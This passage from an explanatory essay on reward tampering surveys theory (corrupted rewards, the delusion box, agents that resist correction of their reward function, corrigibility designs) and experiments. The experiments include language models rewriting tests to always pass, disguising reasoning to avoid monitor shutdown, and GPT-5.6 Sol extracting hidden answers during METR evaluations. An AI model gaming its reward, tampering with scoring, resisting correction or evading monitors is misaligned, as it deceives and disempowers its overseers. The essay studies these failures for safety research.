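holds at every step. Later they lift the limit, and the agent can reach situations in which $R_t$ is 1 although $E_{1,t}$ is 0, more easily than it can fetch an apricot. Training up to that point has rewarded exactly the same actions whether they came from an aim to deliver apricots or from an aim to get the button pressed. So an agent's good behaviour under the limit is weak evidence about what it will do without it. A school that trains its tutor on text messages and then gives it a login has lifted a limit of this kind.

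### Two worlds with the same rewards

Cohen's agent treats whatever number arrives as its reward. A designer might instead build an agent that treats the number as fallible evidence of a true reward. If this agent saw the paper in front of the camera, it would conclude that the reading was wrong. Everitt and colleagues analysed this kind of agent in their 2017 study of corrupted reward and found that it can still fail badly.

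In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where $C$ is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that environment would have collected. The worst-case regret of a policy is its regret in whichever possible environment suits it least.

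Their impossibility theorem concerns rewards on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that, for all the agent knows, any true reward function could be combined with any corruption function. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of possible environments. Then for every policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and length of time $t$,

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\check\pi}\,\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t)$$

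In words, Everitt and colleagues show that no policy can have less than half the worst-case regret of the worst policy there is.

Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower. Suppose it has 100 steps and spends each one either in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or baking, where it observes 0. In one possible world, water has short-circuited the sensor, and the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 1 for baking. In the other, the readings are correct. If the robot spends $x$ steps in the shower, its regret is $x$ in the first world and $100 - x$ in the second. These add up to 100, so its regret must be at least 50 in one of the worlds, compared with 100 for the worst policy. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it cannot learn which one it is in, however many steps it takes.

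The general proof works the same way. Every environment has a mirror image with true reward $1 - \dot R(s)$ and corruption $C_s(1 - r)$. The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Any policy's regrets in the two environments add up to the gap between the most and the least true reward a policy could collect, so at least one of the regrets is at least half that gap.

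Everitt and colleagues don't find this result surprising, since the theorem allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. Real exam marks do have a connection with what learners know, since a learner who gets 90 usually knows more than one who gets 20. The theorem shows that an agent has to assume some connection between observed and true reward, and that it cannot get this assumption from the rewards themselves.

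A second theorem in the same paper is more worrying because it holds even under assumptions that should help, such as a limit on how many states can be corrupt and plenty of states with high true reward. In some sets of environments, the agent that pursues true reward still does almost as badly as possible, as does an ordinary agent that pursues observed reward. The proof needs at most two corrupt states. After exploring, the agent that pursues true reward settles on a state whose reading seems to indicate the highest true reward, but another environment has identical readings and that state is corrupt there. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it never gets evidence against a falsely high reading. An agent that can learn about a state without being in it is less vulnerable to this error, and one of the two remedies that Everitt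 and colleagues investigate builds on this.

### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Everything so far assumes an agent that tries to maximise either observed or true reward. Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training probably won't produce such an agent.

Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward. Similarly, suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever in the robot recognises rubbish and picks it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious motive to press it, because thoughts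 about the button did not produce its past successes. It may even have a motive to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. Turner thinks this is roughly why most people who know what cocaine does don't take it.

According to this objection, the tutor could know for certain that the stored record determines its reward and still prefer to teach Italian, because an agent can form the proximal hypothesis without caring about the record.

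Turner argues that selecting agents that collect a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive fitness but did not produce people who make fitness their main aim.

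Turner's reply relies on the same ambiguity that worries Cohen. If the training data cannot distinguish reward from the things that accompany it, they favour neither the aim of getting reward nor the intended aim. A tutor that does not want reward might want the learner to know Italian, or it might want high marks, smiles or well-formed letters. Turner's argument therefore weakens the case for expecting the tutor to seek reward, but it gives the school little assurance that the tutor has the right goal.

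The essay's scope is also narrower than its title. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest is built to maximise reward. Turner also expects generally intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, as a secondary motive, and allows that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since the tasks have reward in common. An agent can also interfere with its reward without wanting reward. Turner reports a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values.

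Replying to Turner in the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen suggests dropping the word "reward" and imagining an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. In each game, the agent has to discover what counts as success, and it can only do so from something it observes, such as the score. Whatever we call this observation, the agent treats it as information about its goal, and might control its physical cause. A chatbot that has come to aim at hearing "perfect, that's great" could likewise try to control what its microphone picks up.

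He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it. He makes an exception for narrow systems like the chess program, where he thinks "it believes reward comes from winning" and "it just wants to win" describe the same thing. He thinks evolution is a slow and crude optimiser. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on situations that have never happened.

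The video game argument is Cohen's best, and it is stronger the more often the agent's goal changes. An AI tutor that teaches only Italian could acquire a fixed aim during training and never need to consult its reward again. Silver and Sutton's agents are more like Cohen's player, because the user can keep setting new goals and her feedback keeps changing the reward function. The agent can read her request, but it would have to learn from its rewards how to weigh sleep against steps. An agent that ignored where its reward came from would therefore be at a disadvantage, though this does not prove that the agent would value reward above everything else.

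### When thinking about reward pays

*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, examines when this disadvantage is large enough to matter. Its author calls a model "reward-seeking" if it habitually reasons about wanting reward, for its own sake or as a means to something else, and acts accordingly. The author had seen models develop such reasoning during work on an earlier paper about scheming, and wanted to know whether it was an accident of that training.

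In the simplest case, a model trains on one task. It reasons about reward with probability $p$, succeeds at a rate $a$ when it does and at a rate $b$ when it doesn't, so its expected reward is $pa + (1-p)b$. Training that follows the slope of this quantity changes the log-odds of reasoning about reward in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(a-b)$$

Reward-seeking therefore spreads only while it works better than tackling the task directly, and it spreads slowly while it is rare. Both success rates also improve with practice. With invented values of $p = 0.01$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, the push towards reward-seeking is about 0.003, while the push on direct skill, $(1-p)\,b(1-b)$, is about 0.21, or seventy times as strong. If the learning rate is the same for both, the model gets good at the task long before it regularly thinks about reward.

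Adding tasks can reverse this. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and each adds a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to every other task, because working out what the grader checks is useful in all of them. The total push is then about a hundred times larger, or 0.30. If the tricks that solve one task don't help with the others, the push on direct skill stays at 0.21, and reward-seeking can take over before direct skill catches up. In the post's simulations, a model that is initially less inclined to seek reward needs more varied training before reward-seeking takes over, but enough variety can make up for a very small initial inclination. This holds if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers to new tasks at least as well as direct skill.

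The author warns against taking the details seriously. The model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, and assumes that getting better at a task directly does nothing for an agent that also thinks about reward, which is surely false. No experiment has yet confirmed its predictions, although the post sketches how to test them on language models. The model states Turner's concession about varied tasks more precisely, but it isn't evidence that any particular AI model seeks reward.

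The conclusion may also be too specific. A commenter points out that arithmetic carries over between tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. "Work out what this learner needs" could carry over from Italian to Spanish just as well as "work out what the marker rewards", and the two lead to the same lessons as long as the marks are accurate. The second has an advantage only where the reward is wrong. When Cursor's Composer could avoid a penalty by making a broken tool call, a model that reasoned about how its reward was computed would have found this workaround sooner than one that reasoned only about the user's code. Each reward error during training therefore favours attention to the reward process, in addition to the behaviour it directly encourages. Drawing reward from anything an agent can observe would supply many varied tasks and many such errors.

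What a model has learned before this training also matters. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from Geodesic, which studies models before heavy reinforcement learning, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. The post treats the model's reasoning as underspecified by the reward function. Turner had not tried to analyse how pretraining on text would change his argument. Although a language model has read a great deal about good teachers, it has also read a great deal about exams, graders and cheating, so it may try strategies aimed at the grader much earlier than a robot that knows only rubbish and bins.

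A model that does reason about reward still has to decide what the word refers to. In reply to a question under the *Physics of RL* post, its author lists three possibilities: what the grader wants, what will update the model's weights, and the number in a particular memory location. The post doesn't try to determine which of these a reward-seeker would adopt, but the author thinks a model guided by what a good grader would approve of might behave perfectly well. The commenter who asked the question notes that an agent can also do great harm while treating the grading process as fixed. The tutor that had its learner memorise six letters is a smaller example, since it didn't need to reason about the school's records to do so.

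## When does an agent have a reason to tamper with its reward process?

An agent that plans for reward gains from tampering only if its actions can affect the reward process and the way it scores plans gives it credit for the result. Researchers can check both conditions before training by drawing a causal influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper, because they think that isolating or encrypting the reward process may work for now but that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most defences.

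### Reading an incentive from a diagram

In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for something it tries to maximise, such as reward, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and tries to get clicks. In the diagram of this example, arrows run from the posts to the clicks, from the posts to the user's opinions, and from her opinions to the clicks. Controlling her opinions is therefore a possible instrumental goal, meaning a goal an agent has as a means to reward. For control of a variable to be such a goal, a chain of arrows must lead from the agent's decision to the variable and on to the reward. The survey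 *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) informally describes this test as a way to find what the agent is both interested in and able to control.

Suppose the user clicks on an ordinary post with probability 0.10, but would click on it with probability 0.15 if a run of polarising posts had first changed her opinions. The extra 0.05 comes only from the change in her opinions. The formal definition isolates this effect by counting the clicks the system would get if it showed its usual posts to a user with the opinions that different posts would have produced.

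A chain of arrows shows only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* proves that whenever the chain exists, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive, but the real numbers may be different. For example, if polarised users click no more than others, the system gains nothing by polarising them. If the diagram has no such chain, there is no incentive, provided no arrow was left out. The proof covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy.

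For the tutor, the decision is what to do this week. A tutor with a login to the school's systems has four chains from that decision to its reward:

- action → knowledge → exam answers → mark → record → reward
- action → satisfaction → record → reward
- action → record → reward
- action → software → reward

The school wants the tutor to earn its reward by improving the learner's knowledge and by satisfying her for good reasons. Taking away the login removes the direct arrows to the record and the software. The arrow to her satisfaction has to stay, because a tutor can't teach someone without affecting how she feels about it. The difficulty of the exam affects the reward, but it is on none of these chains because the tutor cannot change it. The learner's taste in films is also left out because it has no effect on the reward, even though the tutor may well change it.

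Everitt and colleagues also use the rule that if a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Suppose the tutor sets a practice quiz and nobody else sees the result. The tutor would gain nothing by inflating the result, but it might set a harder quiz to find out what the learner doesn't know.

### Changing the function or changing what it reads

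Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to illustrate tampering with the reward function and with the information that function receives. In the grid, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants diamonds.

In the version with a changeable reward function, two squares on the grid set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. Each time the agent steps on one of these squares, the corresponding reward switches between −1 and +1. The function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, but passing the user corrects it. An ordinary agent that plays optimally sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

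In the version with changeable inputs, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the function counts the diamonds that appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

A designer has to say which squares are part of the reward function and which changes to it are legitimate, because the grid doesn't determine this. The same is true of the school's software. A tutor that adjusts the exam's weight on a settings page isn't tampering if the school gave it that job.

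An older word for much of this is wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate themselves and forgot to eat. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) explains that it helps to separate wireheading from the exploitation of a badly specified reward because the two need different fixes. A bad specification can be replaced with a better one, but preventing interference with the measurement requires a design in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal. Similarly, a school can't stop a tutor from overwriting marks by rewriting the exam.

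### The delusion box

The problem of false inputs dates back at least to Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), which describes a device called the delusion box that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to turn any input from the world into any observation the agent likes. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

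Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. All four are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of a rational learner that no real computer could run, and they differ in what they value and how they weigh the future. The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, if honest behaviour would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

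$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent needs to be only about 67% sure that the box exists before it uses it. At 0.9 per step, it needs to be about 91% sure. An agent that earns more reward from honest work therefore needs stronger evidence, but it still uses the box in the end.

An agent with a fixed goal defined by what it observes also uses the box, to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn about the outside world from observations it has made up.

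The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can delude themselves only by replacing what they see with fakes, which blinds them, while the reinforcement learning agent can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less reason to corrupt information that it needs for its decisions. This gives the school little protection, because its tutor learns about the learner from her messages but gets its reward from the record. It could falsify the record and still see how she was doing.

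Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. They argue that the reinforcement learning agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, since it collects a reward of 1 as long as its code stays the same. They show this for a special case in which the only possible replacement is a simple program that always takes the same action and sets its observation to 0.

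*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* presents its results as statements and arguments instead of theorems and proofs, and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that the arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs. The set-up favours tampering. The agent has already explored enough to be as confident as it needs to be that the box exists, and it loses nothing by using the box. The rest of the world cannot read the program the agent gives the box, so the agent, unlike a tutor that alters a record, does not have to worry about whether somebody will check.

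### Replacing reward with a utility function

Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning agents would alter their environments to get rewards, whether or not this achieved their designers' goals. He proposed an alternative that receives no reward, the observation-utility maximiser. This agent has a utility function $U$ that assigns a value to a whole history of actions and observations. It predicts the histories that might follow from each action and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

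If the designers don't know what $U$ should be, the agent can consider many candidates and learn which is most likely to be right. It then values a possible history $h$ at

$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the correct function, given everything in that history. Changing the number on a reward display doesn't help such an agent unless the candidates place value on the display or treat it as evidence.

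*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says that a reinforcement learning agent keeps working against every attempt to stop it from wireheading, but that the problem suddenly vanishes when the agent is replaced with an observation-utility agent. This seems too strong, because the goal-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's paper also has a fixed utility function and still uses the delusion box.

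The goal-seeking agent's function depends only on observations, which the box can fake. A function of the whole history can also depend on the agent's actions, including the one that programmed the box, and give no credit for anything the box displays afterwards. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward function that avoids false inputs exists whenever some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task. In their grid, it could give reward only if the agent goes one step up, then moves to the right, and then stops. But someone who can specify those moves could program the agent to make them without any learning, so the proof doesn't make a suitable function easier to find.

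Demski and Garrabrant see a further problem when the agent learns its utility function from people. The agent might be motivated to drug them if that made its job easier. The formula above doesn't prevent this, because the agent can gain by drugging a person if $P(U \mid h)$ treats what she says while drugged as good evidence of what she values.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

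A less drastic remedy keeps the reward function but changes how the agent uses it when planning. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing machines that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the machine evaluate every future outcome with its current reward function.

Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in place at step $t$, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ the reward it gives for the state $S_t$. At step $k$, an ordinary agent plans to maximise

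$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

and an agent that follows Schmidhuber's principle maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Suppose an agent has ten steps and can deliver one object at each. Its reward function gives 1 for a diamond and 0 for a rock, so ten diamonds give a total reward of 10. The agent could also use two steps to alter the function so that it gives 5 for a rock, then deliver eight rocks for a total of 40. An ordinary agent alters the function to get the 40. An agent that evaluates outcomes with its present function can also predict that it would receive 40, but it scores each rock at 0, so it delivers the diamonds.

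The present function was in place before the decision, so no arrow in the diagram can run from the decision to it. The agent might do better if its present function gave higher rewards, but it can't change the past. It can still change the later functions, but those no longer count in the sum.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) reports an experiment on a similar grid. The agent could push a word that determined which objects gave reward, and there were more rocks than diamonds. An ordinary agent quickly learned to move the word and collect rocks. It received more reward than the agent that used its present reward function but collected far fewer diamonds, so a developer who looked only at the reward curve would have picked the wrong agent.

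The remedy requires the agent to evaluate its reward function on situations that have not happened yet. This is easy if the function is a short program and possible if it is a judge model. It is much harder if the reward comes from a person, because a learner cannot be expected to say reliably today how she would rate an imagined lesson in week eight. The agent would need a model of her present judgement, and the remedy could protect the agent's aims only as well as that model represented them.

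An agent's reason to tamper also depends on how it learns. The agent in the experiment didn't plan with a model of the world. It learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area, and the current reward function determined which estimate it used. Moving the word therefore didn't make rocks look better when the agent was aiming for diamonds. This worked because the designers knew in advance what the reward function might count. An agent trained in the usual way on each reward it receives can learn that tampering brings more reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expect most agents that plan with a model to be fairly easy to convert, but think agents without one may be harder.

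### The cost for correction

An agent that judges by its present reward function may try to stop anyone from changing it, though it doesn't try to make the function easier to satisfy. Suppose its function wrongly gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The agent again has ten steps. On the shortest route, it passes the user after delivering five rocks, and she corrects the function, so it will spend the other five steps delivering diamonds. If it took a detour around her, it would deliver one fewer object.

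If the agent takes the correction into account, it scores the short route at $5 - 5 = 0$ and the detour at 9, because its present function counts the diamonds it would deliver later as a loss. It therefore avoids the user and collects rocks to the end. Everitt and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the only incentive such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it, which is a problem when the function is wrong, as it is here.

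Alternatively, an agent can plan as if it would always keep its current reward function. It scores the short route at 10 and the detour at 9, so it takes the short route past the user, who corrects it. If it has already delivered five rocks, it may then spend several steps removing them to make room for diamonds. A tutor that planned this way wouldn't resist a change from exam results to conversation in week six, but it also wouldn't prepare for the change, even if the school had announced it in week one.

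Such an agent is indifferent to correction, so it isn't fully cooperative. If the user stood one step off the shortest route, the agent wouldn't visit her, because it would collect one fewer object. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or strangers. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function or to let the user change it.

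The learning algorithm may determine the choice without anyone making it deliberately. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will next take the action it currently thinks best, and Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that it may naturally ignore future changes. SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, and some variants may take future changes into account.

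The results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. This fails if people can read the function and respond to it, for example if learners study differently when the school publishes how it rewards its tutor. The function must also reward only states of the world, not its own settings. If the agent takes changes to the function into account, the function must also reveal nothing about what will happen next. If an update contained information about the next exam, the tutor could want the update for that reason.

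*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan and others as showing that self-modification is harmless when an agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, and dangerous when it uses whatever function it will have later. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may change itself out of indifference. "Harmless" here means that the agent keeps its goals, but its reason to keep them is also a reason to resist people who want to correct them.

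*Utility Engineering* (2025) found something similar in language models' stated preferences. It compared how models valued various outcomes, including futures in which one of their own preferences had flipped. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but this doesn't show that they would have acted to prevent a change.

### Accepting correction without a penalty

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes that people request through designated channels. Simple incentives don't achieve this. In Hudson's example, an agent heading for a target has to cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers forbid the agent from refusing a request, it detours to press the button, and if they reward it for accepting, it goes out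 of its way to trigger requests.

Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, and then rewards each action by how well it would have turned out if the agent had refused. The agent gets a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. In symbols, if $Q(s,a_0)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and refusing, judged by the original goal, the new reward is

$$R_C = Q(s,a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}(\text{accepts})$$

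where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0, so later rewards don't count. With invented values, and a bonus of 0.1:

| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target, refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight to the target, accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Presses the button first, refuses requests | 8 | 8 |
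| Presses the button first, accepts requests | 8 | 8.1 |

Accepting is now best, and pressing the button only wastes time. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has, provided that outcomes depend on the agent's actions and not on the goal behind them. The agent must lose at least a little by disabling requests, because otherwise it would have no reason not to. Hudson reports that the method worked in gridworlds, and that a version given to language models as an instruction greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting them down.

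The agent also needs good estimates of what would happen if it refused. An agent that always accepts gets no further experience of refusing, so errors in these estimates could go unnoticed. The method makes an agent willing to accept corrections, but somebody still has to see that one is needed. A tutor could accept every change the school made and still teach badly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which instead ranks access to the off switch above the task, proves that responsiveness to human control and benefit to humans are logically independent.

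An agent can also plan for changes without resisting them if it treats the correct reward function as a fact about the user that it can learn but not influence. In the rocks and diamonds grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible, as long as it knows her update is trustworthy. Like the tutor with its practice quiz, it only wants her answers to be informative, so it still has a motive to interrogate her. If the designers misjudge how her answers relate to what she wants, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

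### False inputs

Judging imagined futures by the present reward function does not remove an agent's reason to falsify the function's inputs. If the function counts the diamonds a camera shows, it also counts fakes taped to the lens, both now and in any future the agent imagines. Likewise, a tutor that scores imagined records with the school's present software will give a falsified mark of 100 a high score.

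Everitt and colleagues therefore take up Hibbard's proposal to compute rewards from the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. An agent that plans with a model estimates the state of the world from everything it has seen and done. Suppose its camera shows four diamonds in the goal area, but it remembers taping pictures of them to the lens and gives each diamond a 1% chance of being real. A reward based on the number of diamonds seen would be 4, while one based on the expected number of real diamonds would be 0.04.

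A reward function that depends on an agent's beliefs can give the wrong rewards after the agent's model is retrained. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function designed for the first model would then reward the opposite of what it used to. An agent that foresees such changes may try to prevent retraining, whereas one that ignores them has no reason to interfere, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

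Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for errors that obviously harm the agent, since developers would probably notice them, but it is less convincing for errors that raise the agent's score. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a reward function misreads an agent's beliefs, the agent can game it by getting into exactly the belief states that the function misreads.

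The agent must also have had a reason to form beliefs about the thing its reward is meant to track. If its model learns only to predict observations, it will represent the real diamonds only if their positions sometimes affect what it observes. In the grid they do, because the agent starts with a clear view and can clear its lens again. Similarly, a tutor that talks to its learner every week can form a belief about her Italian that doesn't depend on the school's record, and overwriting the mark wouldn't change that belief. If the tutor saw only the stored marks, it would have little reason to represent her knowledge separately from the record, and a reward based on its beliefs could still reward it for changing the record.

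## Have trained systems tampered with what scores them?

Language models have tampered with their reward in experiments since at least 2024, though very rarely at first. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model that had learned simple kinds of gaming would then change its own reward. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, report that it did so in fewer than 1% of cases, and that further training did not remove the behaviour. Because the tampering grew out of gaming, a developer who tolerates small exploits may end up with larger ones.

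Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could lead people to lose control of AI, and rated how well each study supported its conclusion. They call the evidence on reward hacking, a common name for both gaming and tampering, "weakly plausible". They mean that some evidence supports the concern but has serious limits, not that the risk is small. One limit is that the experiments were artificial, and nobody had confirmed that models would do the same under natural conditions. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and the most important evidence is newer.

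A rate below 1% is also less reassuring in training than in a test. If a model successfully tampers in one of every thousand attempts at a task, a training run of a million attempts will reward it for tampering a thousand times, and each reward makes tampering more likely.

### Rewriting the tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed this process in two small language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, learning to solve programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang allowed the models to edit the function that ran the tests, but never suggested that they do so.

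Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass either. After about ten steps, the models went back to solving the problems, with little success because the problems were hard for them. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with ones that only printed a message and always passed. They mostly used this strategy for the rest of training. The same pattern appeared in five separate runs of each model.

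The size of the rewards helps explain this sequence. Let $s$ be the chance that a program passes the real tests and $h$ the chance that it passes the rewritten ones. If the code compiles either way, rewriting the tests gains the model an average of

$$3(h - s)$$

points. At first $h$ and $s$ were both low, so there was little to gain. Once a model had found a test that couldn't fail, $h$ was 1, and a model that could solve one problem in ten would gain 2.7 points per attempt by rewriting.

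Wu and Tang confirmed that models return to rewriting tests because they earn too little reward from solving problems honestly. When they used easier problems, the larger model kept solving them and never returned to rewriting, although the smaller one did. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, both models returned to rewriting sooner. According to the formula, even a model that solves nine problems in ten can gain reward by rewriting tests. But a model that has stopped trying may never find a rewrite that works, so early success at solving problems gives some protection.

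The models clearly tampered here, since they changed the code that produced their reward. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because Wu and Tang gave the models access on purpose. They point out that developers can usually withhold permission to edit the tests.

Wu and Tang also used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to identify patterns of activity inside the models associated with taking shortcuts, with deception and with awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut pattern correlated most closely with rewriting the tests. When an attempt that rewrote the tests was compared with one that didn't, the rewriting attempt scored higher on this pattern 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for unrelated patterns such as formality. Wu and Tang suggest that the models treated rewriting mainly as a shortcut, and less as a plan to defeat an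 evaluator. A correlation like this can't establish what a model wants, but it fits Turner's view that an agent can interfere with its reward without wanting reward.

Wu and Tang cite Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), along with two other studies, as evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, including deception that persists after training. Their own experiment measured only hacking in programming tasks, so it doesn't test that claim.

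One remedy is to subtract reward whenever a monitor detects a hack. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that such penalties prevented the hacks the monitor could detect, but the models still learned the ones it missed. A developer who sees detected hacking fall to zero therefore can't conclude that the model has stopped hacking.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

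METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means any attempt to exploit bugs in the evaluation environment or to use a strategy that the task forbids. METR's tests estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model can complete half the time.

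In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. Both are gaming, because the model read things it wasn't supposed to see but did not change how METR scored it.

METR's estimate of the model's ability depended enormously on what it did with these attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
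|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 80% if METR counts it as success, and 60% (three out of five) if METR leaves out the cheating attempts. The model's horizon is therefore below 20 hours by the first rule and above it by the other two.

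None of these rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it can take a shortcut on a task it is able to do. Counting it as success gives a model that found the answer the same credit as one that worked it out. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

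METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the highest figure would be doubtful even without the cheating. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

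When an agent is trained on measurements and test results, a high score is therefore evidence that it is good at the task, good at finding gaps in the test, or both. The developer needs to find out how the agent got the score, and this gets harder as agents improve, because a better agent may also be better at hiding what it did. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could be more worried about a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

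METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

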